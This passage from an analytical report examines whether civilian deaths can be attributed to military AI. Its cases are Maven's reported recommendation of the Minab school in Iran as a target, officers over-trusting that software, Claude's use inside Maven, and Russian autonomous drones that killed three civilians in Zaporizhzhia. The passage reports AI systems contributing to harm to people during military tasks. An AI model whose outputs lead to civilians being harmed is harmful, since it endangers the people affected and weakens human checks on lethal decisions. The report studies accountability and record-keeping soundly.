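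Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that Central Command's answer implied the military was not recording its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right, though a spokesperson's answer is weaker evidence than the military's files. The software could keep logs that the press office has never seen or is not allowed to release, but people outside the military who count deaths would still be unable to tell whether AI was used.

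The 2023 instruction was meant to improve the military's records by having every command store its civilian-harm cases in a standard form on a shared data platform. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Army had stopped funding the platform and that it was not delivered on 1 October 2025 as planned. The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary responsible did not agree that a plan to ensure compliance was necessary. Even a finished platform might not have shown whether AI was used, because the minimum data required would have been the same.

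Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties had shrunk from ten people to one by early 2026, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. Soon afterwards the deputy defence secretary ordered all branches of the military to adopt the Maven Smart System by September. The system was already in use against Iran.

### Labels and proposed rules

The nearest thing to a log is the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), which the NGA was putting on some of its intelligence products by June 2025. Whitworth told an audience that month that no human hands had touched these products. The label also shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result, or did both. Whitworth wanted commanders to have this information so they could ask further questions before relying on a product.

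Software fills in the label automatically, which suggests that recording AI's part in a strike would be technically easy. But the label was introduced more than a year after al-Rawi's death, and it is attached to a piece of intelligence, not to the strike that follows. If software found a vehicle in an image and an analyst confirmed the finding, the image might not qualify as machine-generated. The label would help an investigator only if somebody copied it into the file on the strike, and the minimum data required for civilian-harm cases do not include it.

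The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes new guidelines for these systems but mentions no requirement to log their use in each strike. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that it is almost impossible to understand how such AI reaches a decision. A log would not change that, but it could record what the software recommended and what people did next.

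### What nobody can count

Moore's interview is evidence that AI was involved in a general sense, because AI helped find targets for the operation in which al-Rawi apparently died. Applying the stricter tests requires facts about this one strike. For the but-for test, an investigator would have to know whether analysts had already found the target when the software flagged it. The autonomy test depends on what the person who approved the strike saw and how long they spent on it, but Moore's assurance about human checks describes only the usual procedure.

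The unintended-harm test depends mainly on how the software classified the car. If it correctly identified a militia vehicle, it did what its operators wanted, even though they did not want to kill the student standing nearby. Under the primary-cause test, no authority is likely to name AI as a main cause if its investigators never examine the software.

Without Moore's interview, there would have been little reason to consider Al-Rawi's case for incident databases, which depend on news reports. No similar interview accompanies the latest official figures, from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon now also uses). Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) puts the number of civilians killed by three American strikes in Yemen in 2025 at 153 and never mentions AI. Moore had said in 2024 that AI was helping to find rocket launchers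 in Yemen, so Maven could well have contributed to some of the later strikes. On the public evidence, anywhere from zero to 153 of these deaths could have involved AI. Even the upper limit is doubtful, because for one of the strikes the report's table gives 68 dead and 47 injured, while the text gives 47 dead and 68 injured. If the text is right, the total is 132.

Evidence that AI was used in an attack can also emerge years later. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two farm workers on their way home, Khaled Mustafa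 Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost an arm.

If that account is right, the two deaths are much more likely than al-Rawi's to pass the but-for test, and they happened more than four years earlier. The public did not learn of Maven's role until long afterwards. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so his friends would not have been officially counted as civilian deaths even if every use of AI had been logged.

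## Iran, February 2026: the strike on the school in Minab

Evidence that software helped select the school in Minab as a target came out within seven months, far sooner than after the Barisha raid. It comes from unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. The accounts mostly agree that the mistake began when intelligence staff failed to update an old record. They differ on whether AI helped turn that mistake into a strike.

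### From naval base to primary school

Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times studied satellite images and found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby disappeared, and the building gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

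The base next to the school stayed in use. Human Rights Watch (2026) places the school on the inner border of the Guard's compound. But Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, pointed out that an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The attack came before midday on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, while children were in class. Two missiles hit the school in quick succession, according to Iranian officials cited by Reuters (2026). They were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States uses among the countries in the war. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the compound. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who had worked on protecting civilians, thought the evidence suggested "perfectly precise" strikes, according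 to Polskie Radio. The missiles apparently hit what the military had aimed at, so the error was in the choice of target.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). This was not a formal admission, and the Pentagon had still not accepted responsibility five months after the strike (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

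### The death toll

The published tolls differ by about 20, and the later ones nearly agree.

| Who gave the figure | Reported by | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | The New York Times | at least 175 | most of the dead |
| Iranian officials in Geneva, March | Reuters | not stated | 168 |
| A UN communication citing information received, July | EconoTimes | at least 168 | not stated |
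| Amnesty International | Amnesty International | 156 | more than 120 |
| Ebrahim Taheri, Minab's prosecutor | Shalev | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |

Some of the differences look like mistakes made as the figures were passed on. The number 168 appears in March as a count of children and in July as a count of all the dead, so one could be a garbled version of the other. The prosecutor's list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155, not 156. The figure of 175 spread early, and American writers repeated it, including Crootof and Turse (2026) in *Pentagon Report*.

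The UN mission's death toll of 157 is probably the best figure. Its members are independent experts (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), and in the same report they accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so they had little reason to accept its numbers uncritically. Airwars also spent months collecting the names and ages of the dead from public sources, so others can check the toll person by person. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school.

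Unlike the Gaza lists, the Minab case involves a particular strike with a known number of victims. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

### How the school stayed on file as a target

American commanders draw targets from a central database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

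These weaknesses are on the public record, but what happened to the school's entry is known only from anonymous sources. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, gave Central Command data on the building with a code that marked it as a military target, and officers there used the outdated data to create coordinates for the missiles. Ali and Stewart (2026), of Reuters, also citing unnamed sources, reported the same day that outdated data may have been to blame.

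An analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official database, and the information never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Senator Kaine's office repeated this account in a letter to the defence secretary and complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a target, but the letter cites public reporting, so it is not separate confirmation.

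*US Strike on a School in Iran* (Kalinin, 2026), in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, summarises a second account of the note, from Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026. This may not be independent confirmation either. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with the story but describes the Defense Intelligence Agency's reply to Bloomberg, which suggests that the newspaper and Bloomberg share some reporting.

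Old satellite pictures explain less than they seem to. The Decoder says they were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had been there for at least two years, and an analyst who looked at the site that year noticed the changes. The pictures the military used may therefore have already shown a school. Albergotti's explanation is that reviewers who believed the area was military had little reason to doubt it unless they compared newer pictures with older ones.

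Three people told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had bypassed repeated alerts that outdated intelligence needed rechecking. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the Pentagon's software platform for developing targets, and CNN's sources thought that bypassing them had directly contributed to the strike.

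### Maven's recommendation

Sources involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day of the war. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still labelled the school a Guard facility at the time. Some people at Central Command then placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

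According to Kalinin, Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, and some Central Command staff expected it to spot outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. It apparently did not do so in this case. One Pentagon representative who took part in the review said that the military had been sure of its intelligence, and that it had learned from Minab never to be too sure. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of the same investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists three causes: outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and excessive trust in AI.

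None of these accounts explains why Maven recommended the school. It may have pulled every building coded as part of the Guard's compound into one list, in which case "recommended" means little more than "copied from the database". Or it may have ranked the school above other sites by some criterion of its own, which would give the software a larger part in the choice. Maven's logs for this target, if it kept any, could show which happened.

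The number of targets made a mistake of this kind likely. The Decoder reports that the military's software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if 99.9 per cent of them were correct, about one would be wrong.

### The people who could have stopped it

Several groups could have caught the error after the site entered the list, including the staff whose job was to reduce harm to civilians. Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90 per cent and that Central Command's specialists, by then reduced to one person, had not assessed the site. According to Crootof, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work under President Biden and eliminated the positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The cuts are well documented, but it is uncertain whether a full team would have examined this building, because with 1,000 targets on the first day,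 ten people would have had 100 each.

The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are supposed to check old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but sometimes do not in the opening days of a war. American doctrine also has an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this step.

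Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the newspaper on the record that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a "moribund" career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

The last human decision was the approval, and less is known about it than about the earlier ones. Under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike, and all the accounts are consistent with someone having approved this attack. But no published account identifies that person or describes what was on the screen at the time.

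Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without sufficiently verifying it. This is hard to reconcile with the building having entered the list because of an old database entry. Both could be true if the intelligence placed the commander somewhere in the wider compound. If it specifically concerned the school building, planners had a reason to attack it that did not come from Maven. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

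### Whether Semafor and Bloomberg can both be right

In March, Semafor's sources blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. In September, Bloomberg's sources described people who trusted software too much, but they also said that an old label was still in the records. The two accounts therefore agree on how the error began. If Maven took the label from those records, it could recommend a school without making any new mistake.

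The accounts conflict over Maven's role in the strike. Albergotti wrote that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and less for fixed sites already on file. If so, Maven would have had little part in the attack on a compound the military had known about for years. Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended the target using the old record before the military struck it.

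Bloomberg's sources were probably in a better position to know, because they had taken part in the review and spoke after it had run for months. Much of Semafor's account comes from former officers explaining how the United States usually selects targets, so it describes what "would have" happened to a site like this one. The officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause spoke 11 days after the strike, when investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command. But people inside a military under investigation may have an interest in blaming a contractor's software instead of their colleagues.

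Bloomberg's report does not contradict Semafor's claim that AI might have caught the mistake. Albergotti meant a different use of AI, in which computer vision compares satellite images pixel by pixel and points out new walls or entrances. Reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have asked for such a comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone did. Maven's list was no substitute for that comparison, but if some officers believed Maven was already looking for outdated information, they had less reason to ask for it. So the military could have relied too much on AI when choosing the site and used too little AI to check it.

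CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's, because officers who bypass a warning are not trusting the machine too much. The people who developed the target may have seen the alerts and dismissed them, while officers later in the process saw only a list that showed no sign of a problem. Or the alerts may have come from a different system.

Even if every source is right, the school might have been hit without Maven. Its entry on the target list had passed several slower reviews in the past, so more review time might not have saved the school. American planners have also made a very similar error without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken it for an arms agency. The planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some officers in 2026 reportedly assumed that Maven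 would find bad data.

The best argument that Maven made a difference is that it sped up targeting. Officers who spend hours assembling a target list have more chances to notice a mistake, and they can give each target more attention when the list is shorter. This argument is reasonable for the campaign as a whole, but for the school, the evidence that Maven was involved is much stronger than the evidence that the children would have lived without it.

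### Crootof's argument about the process

Crootof argued in April that the real fault was a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", and that whether the military had used AI was the wrong thing to focus on. In Crootof's view, a military with that process would kill civilians by mistake whatever software it used.

Her evidence is mostly historical. In 2015 an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and in August 2021 another killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. In both cases, she writes, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. They also found that as special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more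 of them succeeded. The Pentagon therefore knew a major cause of civilian harm and had a military reason to address it, and it had begun to do so before Hegseth scrapped the programme.

This argument is strong on who should fix the problem but weaker as a case that AI did not cause the deaths, which Crootof does not really claim. She warns that AI can "supercharge" accidents by letting an operator attack more targets and by spreading bad data faster, and she thought bad data was the likely cause at Minab. The process she criticises includes a commander's decision to rely on Maven without checking its sources. Bloomberg's later findings support her point about the missing civilian-harm staff, but they make it harder to treat the process and the software as separate explanations.

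The UN mission later concluded that this strike met the wilfulness requirement for a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and counted recklessness as wilfulness. It found that the United States had aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. Anzalone quotes the mission as calling the crime an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes a finding of attacking a civilian object. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had already rejected the idea that the strike was a "blameless mistake". These judgements do not depend on whether Maven recommended the school.

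### What Palantir, Anthropic and Petraeus have said

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. It may well be right about the limits of its responsibility. But that makes the reported expectations at Central Command more troubling, because officers were apparently relying on Palantir's Maven software for a task that the company says was not its responsibility.

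The second part depends on what counts as a cause. Bloomberg's sources did not claim that Maven ordered the attack or invented the target, and Palantir's statement could be true even if Maven put the school on a list. The company also has an interest in the answer. By November, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), its message in Washington emphasised the protection of civilians.

Anthropic's part is even less clear. Its model Claude was in use within Maven during the war, and the strike came days after a public dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military uses of AI, which encouraged speculation that Claude was to blame. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped intelligence officers identify points of interest. According to Amnesty International, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not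 know whether or how the company's software had been used. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* that he also said a human makes the final decision.

Amodei's answer suggests that a developer can supply a model for use in war and be unable to say afterwards whether the model contributed to a particular death. Any count that relied on AI companies to report such deaths would have missed those in Minab. His answer is not evidence that Claude was uninvolved.

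David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said at a conference in India on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a person had decided to strike. EconoTimes presents this as his own assessment, not as a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, since a person approves strikes in every account of the American system. His remark leaves open whether that person had time, or any reason, to question the target.

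### The unpublished inquiry

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were asking for the results by July.

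On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months by then, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's story by Crust News, a small outlet. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November.

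The delay in publishing the report leaves the count unsettled. People close to the inquiry have named excessive trust in AI as one of several causes, but no authority has officially endorsed that finding. If the published report includes it, Minab could become the first of these cases to pass the primary-cause test. If the report attributes the strike only to the database and the people who maintained it, the strike will fail that test, even though Maven may still have recommended the school.

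## Ukraine: drones that steer themselves to the target

In Gaza, Iraq and Iran, militaries had usually finished using the targeting software before they fired. In Ukraine, software steers some drones until they hit. A pilot has usually chosen the target, and the target is usually a soldier or a military vehicle. Drones that apparently choose their own targets are much rarer and more recent, but one killed three civilians in July 2026.

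### Why both sides put software on drones

The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone steers it into the target by hand while watching live video from its camera. This requires a radio link, which both armies jam by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, describes small Russian jammers that protect the area around a valuable vehicle and larger ones that cover much more ground. Hills and buildings can also cut the link. Ukraine's jamming frequently interferes with its own drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's drone forces at the time.

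The signal therefore often fails in the last stretch of the flight, when the pilot has to aim. A drone that follows the target with its own camera can finish the attack without a signal. Both armies also hope to rely less on human operators, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War. This matters especially to Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers. According to CSIS, people can learn to use a self-guiding drone in half an hour to a day.

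Drones can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* notes that these drones have drawbacks too. But they show that some attacks would have got through the jamming without AI.

### From target lock to target choice

| Level | What the person does | What the software does |
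|---|---|---|
| Target lock | Finds the target and confirms it | Steers the drone over the last stretch |
| Automatic recognition | Decides whether to attack what the software has marked | Finds and labels likely targets in the video |
| Independent selection | Sends the drone to a site or an area | Chooses what to attack there and steers into it |

Target lock is the basic form of terminal guidance. In one widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can still make small corrections after locking on if the link to the drone survives. If the link fails, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks into view or a soldier raises his hands. A person has still decided to strike, but a little earlier than with a piloted drone and without the chance to change that decision.

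Automatic recognition can make the pilot's decision less meaningful. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that AI can see a target from a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who approves a target he cannot make out is relying on the software much as the Israeli officers relied on Lavender. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that during trials in combat, the software often missed targets that pilots could see.

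A drone that selects its own target is an autonomous weapon, but it may use the same recognition software as a drone that waits for a pilot's approval. So, as with the Patriot missile, it may be impossible to tell from the equipment alone whether a person made the final choice.

### How common each level is

Target lock was still rare in 2024. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it built, according to CSIS. Target lock has since become common. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an August summary of a New York Times investigation, says machine vision is in use "at scale" for locking onto a target that an operator has already chosen. AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reports that Ukraine already uses AI to fly drones at targets. Ukraine also uses AI on longer-range drones that attack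 supplies behind the front, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

Most assessments have been sceptical that drones can select targets on their own. In 2025, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said full autonomy was "really far" from deployment at the front. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* called it well out of reach and likely to remain so. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН still reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI could not fully replace the operator.

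By then both sides were trying to do that. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Earlier, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position and decided together when to strike. That was a decision about timing, and a person may well have chosen the position beforehand.

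The evidence for Russia is stronger but comes mostly from Ukrainian analysis of wreckage. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia's V2U drone lacks the parts an operator would need to control it, and that observers have seen it select targets independently. But Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still chose the target and that automatic decision-making was "still missing". She may have been describing the usual practice, to which the V2U is an exception.

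On 3 July 2026, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported a claim by a specialist known as "Flash" that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya attack drone on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials were more cautious, saying that the drones had been in testing since May. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating within a few years, but that such a battlefield has not yet arrived. It is likely that, as of late 2026, target lock is common, recognition is spreading but unreliable, and independent selection is still in combat trials.

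### Hit rates, and who claims them

The most widely cited figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS also reports that a unit may need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

Those figures are based on interviews, many of them with companies that sell the software, and CSIS does not describe a controlled test. CSIS also says that self-guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but the success rates it reports work out to between three and a half and eight times as likely.

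The software seems to help weaker pilots most, which fits with the short training. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots usually succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. For a skilled pilot, a rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be roughly one and a half to three times as high.

A "success" also need not be a precise hit. Drone crews expect a self-guiding drone to land within a "reasonable radius" and hit a tank or a trench somewhere, not necessarily at its weakest point. Manufacturers told CSIS that their systems can strike moving vehicles, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says they "can't hit moving trucks yet". The two accounts may describe different products or different months.

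Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty. In his demonstration, a percentage appeared above each vehicle, which suggests that the 80 per cent figure measures the model's confidence. It does not show how often the model is right or how often a drone using it would hit its target.

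### Why drone casualties are not AI casualties

Drones of all kinds now cause most of the casualties at the front. According to a photo caption in WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, small suicide drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of them. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, gave The New York Times a figure of about 70 per cent for both armies in early 2025. Both figures are estimates by people close to the war, not counts, and "casualties" includes the wounded.

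People fly most of these drones, so the share caused by AI must be much lower. If Ukraine used each drone it built in 2024 in one attack, and CSIS's hit rates are right, the 10,000 AI drones would have scored 7,000 to 8,000 hits and the others 200,000 to 400,000. By this rough calculation, AI drones made about 2 to 4 per cent of the hits. The true share could have been higher, because many of the other drones were not attack drones, or lower, because the army had only begun to buy the 10,000. The share has surely risen since, but nobody has published the figures needed to repeat the calculation for 2026.

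Hits also can't simply be converted into casualties, because many drones hit vehicles, equipment or empty positions. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in June 2026 and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 soldiers. The site is a weak source for exact numbers, but if these are roughly right, there were about seven hits for every casualty.

The United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which counts civilians separately, recorded at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. The numbers then rose quickly, and in 2025 as a whole the mission recorded 577 civilians killed by these drones, about 23 per cent of the 2,514 civilian deaths it recorded from all weapons.

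Many of these deaths are poor examples of AI-caused deaths because a pilot could see the victim. In May 2025 the UN's Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. It based this partly on the drones' live video, which let the pilots see whom they were attacking. Counting every drone death as AI-caused would therefore blame software for some of the war's most clearly deliberate killings of civilians.

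### Whether a person should keep the final decision

Ukrainian officials and developers generally say that a person should decide whether to strike. CSIS found that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain" and that operators could override the software. The armed forces' long-term plan also left this decision to people, though it aimed for as much autonomy as possible everywhere else.

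The reasons for this are practical as well as ethical. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and the people Euromaidan Press interviewed worried that drones would misidentify targets and attack their own side. A programmer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", said that systems able to search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely hard to make reliable at scale.

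If the main objection is that the software is unreliable, that objection will weaken as the software improves. Some companies are already planning for that improvement. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told CSIS he hopes pilots will eventually need only to launch a drone and mark a point on the map. Another company, ZIR System, wants its drones to find and attack targets by themselves. Fedorov's account of the tests in Crimea also suggests that the rule has loosened since CSIS's interviews.

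Russia and Ukraine both use command systems that combine drone video with other intelligence and offer commanders a choice of attacks. Each country says that a person makes the choice. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, said in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, that it was "impossible to find out" how far this was true, and that commanders under pressure often do as the AI suggests.

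### The disputed precedent in Libya

For years, the best-known possible case of an autonomous drone killing someone came from Libya. In 2020, forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were retreating from the Tripoli area. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote in March 2021 that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack" without a data link to an operator.

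The panel did not say that a robot had decided to kill a person, although many news reports presented this as the first known case. It named no victim and described no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself. Its use of the word "or" also means that remotely piloted drones could have caused all the deaths. The panel also did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in, and the manufacturer, STM, later said that the Kargu-2 needs an operator's approval to attack a target.

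The report is good evidence that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode was present in a battle, but much weaker evidence that anyone died because of that mode. Such a death may still have happened, since a fighter killed by an autonomous drone during a retreat would have left little evidence of how the drone had selected him.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Unlike the Libyan case, the Ukrainian one has a date, named victims and wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reported in The New York Times that it crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

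Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that its software picked a target there by itself on the final approach, probably propane tanks. Meduza lists their evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. The drone contained a minicomputer made by the American chip company Nvidia. It held images of the terrain and code that, the investigators said, showed what kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

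The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone without an antenna could also fly to fixed coordinates. The main evidence that the drone chose its target itself is therefore the code, which only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined. New York Times reporters saw two other wrecked drones with the Nvidia computer inside, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

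Ukraine has an interest in publicising such a case, but it would have had little reason to invent a drone without an antenna when piloted drones were killing civilians every week. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. The company said it does not sell these parts in Russia and cannot track them after resale.

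Even if the investigators are right, the software's choice of target may not have caused these deaths. People had chosen where to send the drone, and the deaths followed from a navigation failure. The drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and never reached the tanks. A drone with the same faulty steering and a fixed target might have hit the same wall.

Short accounts tend to leave out these details. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the choice of target to the drone in its headline. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor, says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to the investigators, people selected the station and the drone missed its target there.

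The claim that this was a "first" is also narrow. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts similarly considered these the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. If the V2U was already selecting targets at the front, it could easily have killed soldiers earlier. Nobody has documented such a death, but soldiers' deaths at the front are seldom investigated as closely as the petrol station attack was.

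### Steering compared with recommending

Lavender typically erred by picking the wrong man, which an officer could in principle have noticed before the bombing. Terminal guidance only keeps the drone on a target that a pilot has already picked. If the software drifts onto the wrong object after the pilot loses the link, nobody can correct it. But when it works, the drone kills the person the pilot meant to kill.

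The software's contribution to a single hit is therefore easier to estimate than it was in Gaza or Minab. If ordinary pilots hit 10 to 20 per cent of the time by hand and 70 to 80 per cent with a lock, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the hits with a lock would otherwise have been misses. For skilled pilots, the share is about 30 to 60 per cent. These estimates are only as reliable as the manufacturers' and operators' claims they are based on, and they apply to one attempt. If the first drone had missed, the soldier might have reached cover, or a second drone or an artillery shell might have killed him a few minutes later.

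Most of the dead are combatants, whose deaths rarely lead to inquiries like those that followed the strikes on al-Qaim and Minab. The best-documented forecast of an AI disaster also excludes the Ukrainian drones by name. Yet the records may be better than in any of the other cases, because drones film their attacks and Ukraine stores large amounts of the footage in databases such as Delta and OCHI. Its armed forces could probably determine, at least for a sample of strikes, whether the pilot had used a target lock. They have not published such a count, and Russia has said very little about its military AI since 2022.

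## AI incident databases: what they record about war

None of the armed forces in these four cases has published a count of the people it killed with the help of AI, so incident databases are the obvious place to look for one. The AI Incident Database has entries on the targeting systems in Gaza and on the school strike in Minab, and the OECD's monitor has several on each. Neither includes a count of deaths, and adding up the entries does not produce one.

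### What makes an event an AI incident

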